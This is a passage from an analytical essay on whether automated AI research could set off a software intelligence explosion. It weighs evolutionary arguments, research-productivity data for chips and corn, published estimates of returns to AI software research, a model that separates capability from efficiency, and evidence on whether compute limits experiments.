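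All of these results depend on how gains are distributed. The search through plans gives logarithmic returns only if each further step of lookahead is worth about the same, and Sourbut acknowledged that the result depends heavily on this assumption. He made a similar admission about an agent that pursues its most promising ideas first. If each idea is worth half as much as the one before, total progress has a ceiling, but assuming that ideas fall in value already assumes most of the conclusion. The limit on choosing the best proposal fails if a few proposals are vastly better than the rest and the agent can recognise them.

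An agent can avoid logarithmic scaling by building on its results. Suppose it generates 100 proposals, adopts the best and then generates 100 variations on it. If each round offers the same spread of improvements, ten rounds bring a gain of about 25 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 from generating all 1,000 proposals at once. AI researchers work more like this round-by-round search, and they also run experiments, which Sourbut deliberately left out of the question. Whether later rounds offer improvements as large as earlier ones is the original question about D(I), and we can't answer it from the mathematics of search.

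### Did evolution run into diminishing returns?

Evolution is a search that built on its own results for hundreds of millions of years. The forum writer DragonGod thought its outcome suggested that intelligence is hard to improve. DragonGod argued that human dominance depends almost entirely on intelligence, so natural selection should have favoured greater intelligence until the returns diminished. People should therefore be about as intelligent as was worthwhile, given the limits set by energy supply, the size of the birth canal and the basic design of the brain. DragonGod acknowledged that the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, might count against this argument.

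Other forum members replied that most of these limits don't apply to AI. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain already uses 15–20% of the body's energy and competes with other organs for it, while a data centre can be as large as its owner can afford. If a bigger brain made childbirth too dangerous, selection would stop enlarging it even if each further gain in intelligence were as easy to design as the last.

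Others doubted that selection had pushed intelligence as far as it could go. Intelligence may benefit a group more than the individual who has it, because less intelligent members can save energy and rely on the ideas of the rest. Selection acts largely on individuals, so it may have stopped raising intelligence before it reached the level best for the group.

Large differences in IQ within a single country also suggest that selection has been weak, since strong selection tends to remove harmful variation. One reader suggested that more than half of these differences might come from slightly harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet eliminated. Language, which probably made intelligence far more valuable, may be only 50,000 to 150,000 years old, which would have given evolution little time to reorganise the brain.

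DragonGod's argument would be weak evidence about D(I), the effort needed to find a better design, even if selection had reached its optimum. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, so "diminishing returns" here means that a little more intelligence no longer helped survival and reproduction enough to make up for its biological drawbacks, such as needing more food. A species can reach that point while better designs remain easy to find.

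### Brain size and selection pressure

Gwern uses neuron counts in animal brains to show that diminishing returns needn't prevent large effects. A fly has about 250,000 neurons and a mouse has 71 million, but it is hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times as intelligent. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to have added less intelligence than the one before. Even so, evolution produced humans, who went to the moon and drove many other species to extinction.

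Yudkowsky draws a more optimistic conclusion from a narrower comparison, between humans and chimpanzees. People can do vastly more than chimpanzees with brains only about four times as large. He thinks most of this difference in ability comes from how the brain works rather than from its size. If enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, evolution could probably have done it much faster, since organ size can change quickly under strong selection. Better organisation may also have made each added neuron more useful, which would help to explain why brains kept growing despite the disadvantages of larger brains.

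Neurons are a poor substitute for research effort, however, because they are closer to the hardware that a finished AI runs on. Evolution's closest equivalent to research effort is cumulative selection pressure, which depends on how strongly selection favoured a trait and for how many generations. Yudkowsky argues that the path from apelike ancestors to modern humans shows no sign that each gain in intelligence needed far more selection than the last. Natural selection did not get much better at designing brains as the brains improved, so its speed reflects difficulty more directly than the speed of technological progress, where the tools and workforce keep growing.

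Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the path from the earliest brains to the human brain consisted of ten equal steps in intelligence, each taking twice as much selection as the one before. The last step would then have taken slightly more than half of the total selection. Brains have existed for more than 500 million years, so at a constant rate of selection that step would have lasted over 250 million years. The human and chimpanzee lines split only six or seven million years ago, which is little more than 1% of the time brains have existed.

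But the calculation assumes that the difference between chimpanzees and people is a full step. If it were only a fiftieth of a step, six million years would be about what exponential difficulty predicts. There is no agreed scale of intelligence on which to measure the difference. Selection for intelligence may not have been constant either. For most of those 500 million years, evolution favoured speed, camouflage or resistance to disease more than intelligence, while competition within human groups may have favoured intelligence unusually strongly. A few million years could therefore include far more selection for intelligence than their length suggests.

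Yudkowsky also considers that the evidence may be biased, because only a species that has become intelligent can study how it happened. If the last steps were extremely difficult and almost every lineage failed at them, the rare species that succeeded would still see only success in its own ancestry, which would make the steps look easier than they were.

Even a reliable estimate would only measure how hard it was for evolution to improve brains. Evolution can only use small changes that help immediately, whereas engineers can plan ahead, copy good ideas between designs and start again with a new architecture. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects difficulty to rise steeply should explain why engineers would find intelligence much harder to improve than evolution did. This shifts some of the burden of proof, but only for the range that evolution covered, which ends at the human level.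 Difficulty could rise gently up to that level and steeply beyond it, and the fossil record would not show the change.

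## What past research shows about rising difficulty

Economists infer how difficulty has changed by comparing how fast research effort grows with how fast results improve. If a field needs more researchers every year to keep improving by the same percentage, each percentage gain must be taking more work than the last.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for a range of industries, products and firms. It defines research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. On the scale I = ln A, this is the reciprocal of difficulty.

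### Chips and corn

Their best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or 35% a year with continuous compounding. Research effort was harder to measure. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went on chips. They divided the total by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

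That number rose 18-fold in 43 years, while chips kept improving at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year.

The size of the fall depends on which companies' research is counted. It is 8-fold on the narrowest count of the industry, 26-fold on the broadest and 347-fold for Intel alone. The blog Nintil raises the possibility that the result is due to Intel, and that some companies simply got worse at research. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so the later growth in its spending mostly reflects a small company becoming a large one. The 18-fold figure covers the whole industry, including firms that have since disappeared.

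The table compares chips, corn and the whole US economy. As before, β is the rate at which difficulty rises with technology. The last two columns follow from β if no work is duplicated.

| Field | Growth in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | β | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 5 |
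| Corn, 1969–2009, research on seeds only | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | 147 times | 0.14 |
| Corn, 1969–2009, including crop protection | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times | 0.22 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times | 0.29 |

With crop protection included, research productivity fell almost as fast for corn as for chips. But over the periods studied, chip density doubled more than 21 times, while corn yields rose by only about three quarters. So to tell how steeply difficulty rises, we need to know both how much research productivity fell in a year and how far the technology advanced in that year.

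The corn result also depends on the choice of scale and the measure of effort. According to an essay in an OECD book, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 2008, while corn yields rose fairly steadily by 1.5 bushels per acre per year, from about 100 to about 150. Each extra bushel took about the same amount of research, so corn did not get harder to improve on that scale. In percentage terms, growth slowed from 1.5% to 1% a year, so it did get harder, but with a β of only 1. Bloom and colleagues get a β of 4.5 or 7.2 for corn, mainly because they count research aimed at corn, which grew quickly, instead of all agricultural research.

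Research productivity does not always fall. For cotton, it rose by 1.3% a year when Bloom and colleagues included research on crop protection. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad uses findings like these as one of five reasons to reject the singularity hypothesis. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish caught are in shallow water and the rest are deeper and harder to catch. He cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also notes that developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in yields per acre fell by 15%.

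He thinks AI is unlikely to be an exception, and his evidence is Moore's law. The chip industry kept up its pace only through enormous increases in labour and capital, which he calls unsustainable. Many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade, and most of the others thought it already had.

Thorstad's other reasons are more general. A claim of sustained hyperbolic growth needs unusually strong evidence. A few slow steps can hold back a process even if all the other steps get faster. Physical limits will eventually stop hardware progress. Huge gains in hardware also seem to have brought much smaller gains in intelligence. Hardware that doubles every two years improves about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and he asks in what sense AI could have become 33 million times as intelligent.

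The historical findings are good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but much weaker evidence that research done by AI would slow down, which depends on whether difficulty rises faster than research capacity. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21.5 times, while annual research effort doubled about 4.2 times. Each doubling of effort therefore brought roughly five doublings of density, so r was far above the threshold of 1 even though difficulty rose exponentially. It stays above 1 however we count the research, at about 7.2 on the narrowest count, 4.6 on the broadest and 2.5 for Intel alone.

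Thorstad may well be right that the industry can't keep expanding its human workforce at this rate, but in an intelligence explosion the improving technology would supply the extra effort. If research capacity had grown in proportion to chip density, it would have increased about three-million-fold, while an 18-fold increase was enough to maintain the pace.

Such a mild rise in difficulty only slightly delays the explosion in Solomonoff's toy model. If each doubling of computer speed takes 15% more research than the last, as in the chip data, speed becomes infinite after 4.7 years instead of four. Neither figure is a forecast, since chip factories take years to build and AI researchers can't skip that step.

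This reply doesn't work for corn or for the US economy, where r is well below 1. So the disagreement is partly about which fields AI software resembles, and the most direct way to settle that is to estimate r for AI software itself.

### From growth rates to r

The simplest method divides one growth rate by another. In Jones's equation, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to L^λ · A^(−β), where L is research effort. If technology and effort both grow steadily, this rate is constant, so the gain from more effort must exactly offset the loss from harder ideas:

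λ × (growth rate of effort) = β × (growth rate of technology)

Since r is λ/β,

r = (growth rate of technology)/(growth rate of effort)

The method doesn't require a separate estimate of duplicated work, because λ and β matter only through their ratio.

We can try this for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an estimate that the efficiency of training them doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or 1.5 times a year. For effort, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a figure from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who found that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. That is 1.2 doublings a year, so

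r = 1.5/1.2 = 1.25

The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency doubling time runs from 5 to 14 months, which gives values of r from 2 down to about 0.7. This is only an illustration, since the two growth rates cover different periods and OpenAI is one company. But it shows that ordinary uncertainty about one input can put r above or below 1.

Dividing growth rates can also give a badly wrong value of r when growth isn't steady. Suppose technology is proportional to total past effort, so that r is 1, and a team of constant size works for 20 years. Total effort and technology both double between year 10 and year 20, but annual effort doesn't grow, so the division gives an infinite r. When effort has just started to grow faster, as it did at AI companies after the release of ChatGPT, annual effort grows faster than total effort for a while, and the division gives too low a value.

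In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found a large error of this kind in computer chess. They counted a gain of 99 Elo points by the program Stockfish as one doubling of efficiency, and measured effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day to check proposed changes. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives 2.4. Their more careful method gives about 0.83, the estimate mentioned earlier.

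They then fitted a version of Jones's equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. This method uses the timing of progress, including whether the program improved faster when contributors ran more tests. The best fit had λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, meaning that doubling the amount of testing sped up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slowed it by about 28%. The ratio λ/β is 0.83, about a third of the estimate from simple division.

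That estimate for chess is below 1, the threshold for an explosion, but only by slightly more than the standard error of 0.15.

### Estimates for AI software

Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other kinds of software. For each, they used one published estimate of how fast efficiency had grown, and measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. They started with possible values for r from 0.03 to 37 and calculated how much the data narrowed that range.

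Eth and Davidson, at Forethought, made a similar comparison between software progress and growth in the number of researchers. They collected efficiency doubling times for several types of AI, including 15 to 16 months for image recognition, 4 to 6 months for translation and 25 days for the video game Dota. They gave most weight to language models, whose training efficiency had doubled about every 8 months. The cost of running a language model of fixed quality had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown.

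*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects their range for r along with later estimates by Ho and Whitfill and by Davidson and Houlden (2025). The table adds the other results from Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several kinds of AI | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
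| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for problems such as 3-SAT | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

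The ranges aren't strictly comparable. For example, the one for chess is a 95% interval, while those for the other four fields that Erdil and colleagues studied are 90% intervals. Three rows are about computer vision, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

A field can progress quickly without having a high r. Efficiency doubled every nine months in computer vision but only every 6.3 years in linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling. However, the number of authors also grew about nine times as fast in computer vision. Simply dividing each field's rate of efficiency growth by its rate of author growth gives almost the same r, 1.45 for computer vision and 1.51 for linear programming.

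Most of the central values are above 1, including Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. This is some evidence that software progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research and nothing else held them back, but it is far from conclusive because most of the ranges include values below 1. None of the central values is close to the 0.14 for corn or the 0.29 for the whole economy, so those two look like poor guides to AI software.

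### Problems with the data

Headcount is a crude measure of effort. For chess, one could count only the people working on the best programs, or everyone who works on programs that play games. In a young field, the narrower count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller number, which makes r look lower. Headcount also counts a new recruit the same as a leading researcher. Bloom and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using spending and wages to measure effort, since less talented researchers tend to earn less.

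It is also hard to estimate λ and β separately when effort and results both grow smoothly. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used for the US economy, and found a correlation of 0.974 between researchers and productivity. Because the two series are so similar, 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). If we assume that it had some effect, r is much easier to estimate, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. The data can therefore support a low r for the economy, but only under that assumption, which most economists would accept anyway.

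Researchers move into fields that look promising, so fast progress may attract research effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate these two effects in chess but didn't find one.

Growth in computing power may be the most serious problem for predicting a software intelligence explosion. AI researchers now run far larger experiments than they did ten years ago, so if we measure research effort by headcount, we credit them with progress that partly came from the extra chips. If the number of researchers doubles every year while computing power for experiments and software efficiency both quadruple, measuring by headcount gives an r of 2.

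If researchers and computing power contribute equally, so that effort is the square root of their product, then effort doubles 1.5 times a year and each doubling brings only 1.33 doublings of efficiency. In a software intelligence explosion, only the number of AI researchers grows, so each doubling of efficiency adds only half a doubling of effort. The ratio that has to exceed 1 for an explosion is then 1.33 × ½ = 0.67, so the same history that seemed to imply an explosion now implies a slowdown.

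Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. If that requirement fell exactly as fast as efficiency improved, the ratio would return to 1.33. The size of this reduction for useful experiments therefore matters as much as the headline value of r. Past gains may also have depended on computing power in another way, since some improvements may save a lot of it only in very large systems.

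The records for AI are also short. The record for learning by trial and error covers 2015 to 2019, and the estimate uses a single average growth rate. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of efficiency for 3-SAT solvers. They relied on a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, so they assumed efficiency had doubled every two years, as the hardware had.

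Researchers also tend to study fields that have done well. Bloom and colleagues considered many more cases than they reported and kept those for which they could measure effort, which may favour well-organised fields. A survey of algorithms of all kinds, not just those used in AI, found that on problems with very large amounts of data, nearly half of the algorithm families had seen almost no gain in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Language models and computer vision are still the right fields to study if AI keeps improving along the same lines, but the survey would be a reason to expect less progress if AI came to depend on a completely new approach.

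The estimates mostly measure how little computation a system needs to reach an old level of performance. They leave out much of what makes new systems better, and this omission makes them too low. Forethought cites an analysis of techniques applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning and giving a model access to tools. A single technique often improved performance in a particular area as much as training with five times the computation would have. Counting these gains would raise r, while adjusting for growth in computing power would lower it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which is larger.

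### What a finite record can't show

Even a perfect measurement of r would describe only the period it covered. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such a measurement couldn't settle whether growth will be singular, because progress can speed up or slow down later. Ord would still treat a value above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and a value below it as some evidence against. He also warns that measurements of intelligence are rough, while very small differences near the threshold decide the outcome. Most estimates of r for AI software are near the threshold.

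For similar reasons, it is hard to tell from past data whether difficulty rises exponentially, with β constant, or faster than exponentially, with β increasing. A study that fits a single β to the whole record estimates a kind of average, which either pattern could produce.

Estimating β separately for earlier and later progress would leave less data for each estimate. The Stockfish record is unusually good, and it gives a β of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07. If we split it in half, each estimate would have a standard error of at least 0.09, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.13. β could then rise from 0.35 to 0.6 without the change being statistically significant. With λ at 0.39, this undetected rise would move r across the threshold, from about 1.1 to 0.65.

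Moore's law has a much longer record but a similar problem. Both curves in the table fit an 18-fold rise in effort over 21.5 doublings. In the first, each doubling is 14% harder than the last. In the second, the increase in difficulty per doubling starts near zero and rises steadily to about 31% by 2014.

| Doublings of chip density since 1971 | Effort if difficulty is exponential | Effort if difficulty is faster than exponential |
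|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.75 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 21.5 (reached in 2014) | 18 | 18 |
| 43 | 324 | 104,976 |

Over the period the data cover, the curves never differ by much more than a factor of two. This is less than the gap between the two measures of the industry's research, which rose 8-fold by the narrow count and 26-fold by the broad one. After another 21.5 doublings, the curves differ by a factor of more than 300.

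For chips, the distinction would take a long time to affect whether progress could speed itself up. Even on the faster curve, each doubling wouldn't take twice as much work as the last until about 34 doublings after 2014. AI software could reach that point much sooner. Suppose each doubling of efficiency now takes 1.8 times as much work as the last (an r of about 1.2), and this multiple rises by 0.05 each time. It would reach 2, the level at which progress stops speeding up, after only four more doublings. The rough calculation for language models put the multiple anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6, which is too wide a range to detect such a small drift in the record so far.

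## Models that separate capability from efficiency

Estimates of r treat AI research labour as a single quantity, so twice as many AI researchers count as twice the research effort, regardless of their ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, argues that this has an implausible implication: some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

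Tadepalli splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Running more copies of an AI system raises output on the tasks it can do, but not on the others.

### The equations

The model starts from Jones's equation, with research output, R, in place of the number of researchers:

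dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research consists of a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. AI can do the tasks numbered up to α (alpha), and only people can do the rest, so α is 0.9 if AI can do 90% of them. Output on a single task, r(i), is

- human labour + ν × computing power, if AI can do the task
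- human labour alone, if it can't

where ν (nu) is efficiency. Computing power here means the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for training or experiments.

Total research output combines all the tasks:

R = (∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)), over all tasks from 0 to 1

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. The model assumes σ is less than 1, so every task is essential. As σ approaches 0, research goes only as fast as its slowest task.

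Capability and efficiency both improve with technology:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c · A^η

When A rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by about μ%, and efficiency rises by about η%. The constant c sets the starting level. The usual scale sets η to 1, so that doubling A doubles the research labour that a fixed stock of computers supplies.

The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of chips, Z, stay fixed. The chips supply X = νZ units of AI labour, measured in human researchers. If the company divides people and chips between tasks in the best way, and σ is ½, research output is

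R = 1/(α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

This holds until α reaches X/(L+X). Beyond that point, there isn't enough AI labour to cover all the tasks AI can do, so people go back to helping with them and output stays at L + X. The table shows the result for a company with 100 human researchers.

| Tasks AI can do | 900 units of AI labour | 9,000 units | 90,000 units | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 | 400 |
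| 90% | 1,000 | 5,263 | 9,174 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 84,104 | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 90,100 | 100 million |

If AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research output by only 11%, because people's work on the other half limits the total (a Baumol effect). But if a company has only 900 units of AI labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99.9% doesn't increase output, because the same labour has to cover more tasks.

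### Two conditions for an explosion

The table shows two limits on research output. Even with unlimited AI labour, output can't exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), or L · A^(μ/(1−σ)). However many tasks AI can do, output also can't exceed the total labour supply, L + cZ · A^η. In the long run, output grows as A raised to the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ).

The percentage growth rate of technology is δ · R^λ · A^(−β). For it to keep rising, R^λ must outgrow A^β, which requires both

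λη > β

λμ > (1−σ)β

The efficiency condition requires the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough to outpace rising difficulty, after allowing for duplicated work. The capability condition requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough. The factor 1−σ makes this second condition easier to meet when σ is high, because the remaining human tasks then hold research back less.

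Suppose λ and β are both 1 and σ is ½, so difficulty doubles each time A doubles. If η is 2, AI labour quadruples with each doubling, which meets the efficiency condition. But if μ is 0.4, the human-only share shrinks by just 24% per doubling, and the limit it sets on output rises by only 74%. Progress must eventually slow, and raising η to 10 wouldn't help. If μ is 0.6, the limit rises 2.3-fold and an explosion follows. A high μ can't make up for a low η either. If η is 0.9, AI labour grows by only 87% per doubling of A, which is too slow even if AI can do almost everything.

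Forethought's model starts from full automation of AI research. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, but growth can still reach a singularity if the share of those tasks shrinks quickly enough.

The outcome again depends on which of two exponentials grows faster. With I = ln A, difficulty grows as e^(βI), and research capacity eventually grows as e^(bI), where b is λ times the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). The model assumes that β, η and μ are the same at every level of technology. This makes difficulty exponential in I by assumption, so the model can't be used to test whether difficulty grows faster than that.

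*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Suppose an AI system relies on two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Halving the computation that process uses reduces the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again reduces the total to 62.5, but the total can never fall below 50. The first three halvings raise overall efficiency by 33%, 20% and 11%. Even if every halving takes the same amount of work, the difficulty of improving the whole system grows faster than exponentially. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt".

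### Estimating the returns

We can write each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. These ratios are the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β). As with r, we can estimate the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. For the capability returns, we take the rate at which the human-only share shrinks and divide it by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

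Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth. The table lists them as continuous rates, so 0.69 means doubling every year. The last column shows the efficiency returns each estimate would imply on its own.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to run a model at a fixed score on hard science questions | 1.17 | ½ | 1.36 |
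| Computation to train a language model of fixed quality | 0.99 | ⅙ | 1.15 |
| Computation to reach a fixed accuracy in computer vision | 0.92 | ⅙ | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that are the same at every scale | 0.09 | ⅙ | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.92. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

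Running costs get the most weight because they determine how many AI researchers a company can run. However, the running-cost estimate comes from a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025. The lowest figure comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

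Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The automated share then depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. In METR's tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31) once T exceeds four hours. At that rate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

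The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so the calculation borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of AI and the wider economy. The capability returns are then

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

which gives 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Each doubling of total research effort would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, but would raise the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold.

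The margin by which capability returns exceed the threshold is less secure than it looks. The exponent of 1.31 comes from 96 tasks, of which only 15 take longer than four hours and the longest takes 18.5 hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour gives an exponent of 0.52, which lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead has nearly the same effect. With both changes, the returns fall to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

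The assumption that AI can do every short task is also doubtful, because some might require judgment that AI lacks. If AI could never do 1% of research tasks, research output could never exceed a fixed limit, so there would be no explosion in the model's sense. Research could still increase enormously before reaching that limit, which is 10,000 times what the human researchers could produce alone if σ is ½, and 100 times if σ is zero.

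### What the simulations show

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for the six inputs at random from plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The median capability return in the draws is 2.01, well below the central estimate, because the ranges for σ and for the task-length exponent extend further down than up. Efficiency alone falls short of what an explosion requires in 37% of draws, capability alone in 7%, and both in another 7%.

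Tadepalli doesn't treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too focused on past AI development to support a precise probability. The ranges span the published evidence, and the result depends on judgments about which evidence to include. Dropping the lowest efficiency estimate and splitting its weight between the training and computer vision estimates would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.24. Counting growth in computing power for experiments as part of research effort would lower them to about 0.8.

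The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in that outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. Capability passes its threshold in most draws, so the outcome usually depends on efficiency, where the central estimate is just above 1 and the growth rate could plausibly be anything from 0.42 to 2.02. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning exactly how fast the time horizon is growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty.

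Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, and ask how much each extra point adds to research productivity. This doesn't require a list of tasks or a value for σ. By their rough calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each point raises productivity by more than 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That would be about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

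This is compatible with Tadepalli's results, which concern the long run. The loop can be weak today even if both long-run conditions hold. For example, if a company has 100 human researchers and AI adds the equivalent of ten more, doubling the AI labour raises the total by only 9%.

### Computing power for experiments

The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is the computing power researchers use for experiments, since a shortage of it could hold back even a fully automated workforce. The model also leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by AI with better research judgment than any person, because it counts superhuman skill at a task only as greater efficiency. It assumes that enough mediocre work can replace excellent work within each task, though it rejects that assumption for research as a whole.

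Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per researcher. If they are poor substitutes, the ratio should have changed less. The estimate comes from the equation

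ln(computing power per researcher) = σ × ln(pay/price of computing power) + constant

Here σ measures how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, not how easily one research task can substitute for another. Extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, the stock of chips limits how much they can add.

The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that chips wouldn't be a hard limit. Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even though computing power became cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments. Under this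 assumption, the estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

Both estimates are uncertain. They are based on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing for only one company and year, OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly a third of the computing power used for training. They applied this ratio to every company and year, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Calculating computing prices another way lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

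One result favours the version with large experiments. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if only total computing power mattered. But Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also think it unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

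A limit on experiments could prevent an explosion even if the truth lies between these extremes. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending at AI companies. If σ is 1, adding researchers provides only the remaining third of the benefit, so doubling AI labour with fixed chips raises research effort by just 26%. This divides their estimates of r by three, lowering the highest central estimate from 1.89 to 0.63.

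### Replies to the bottleneck argument

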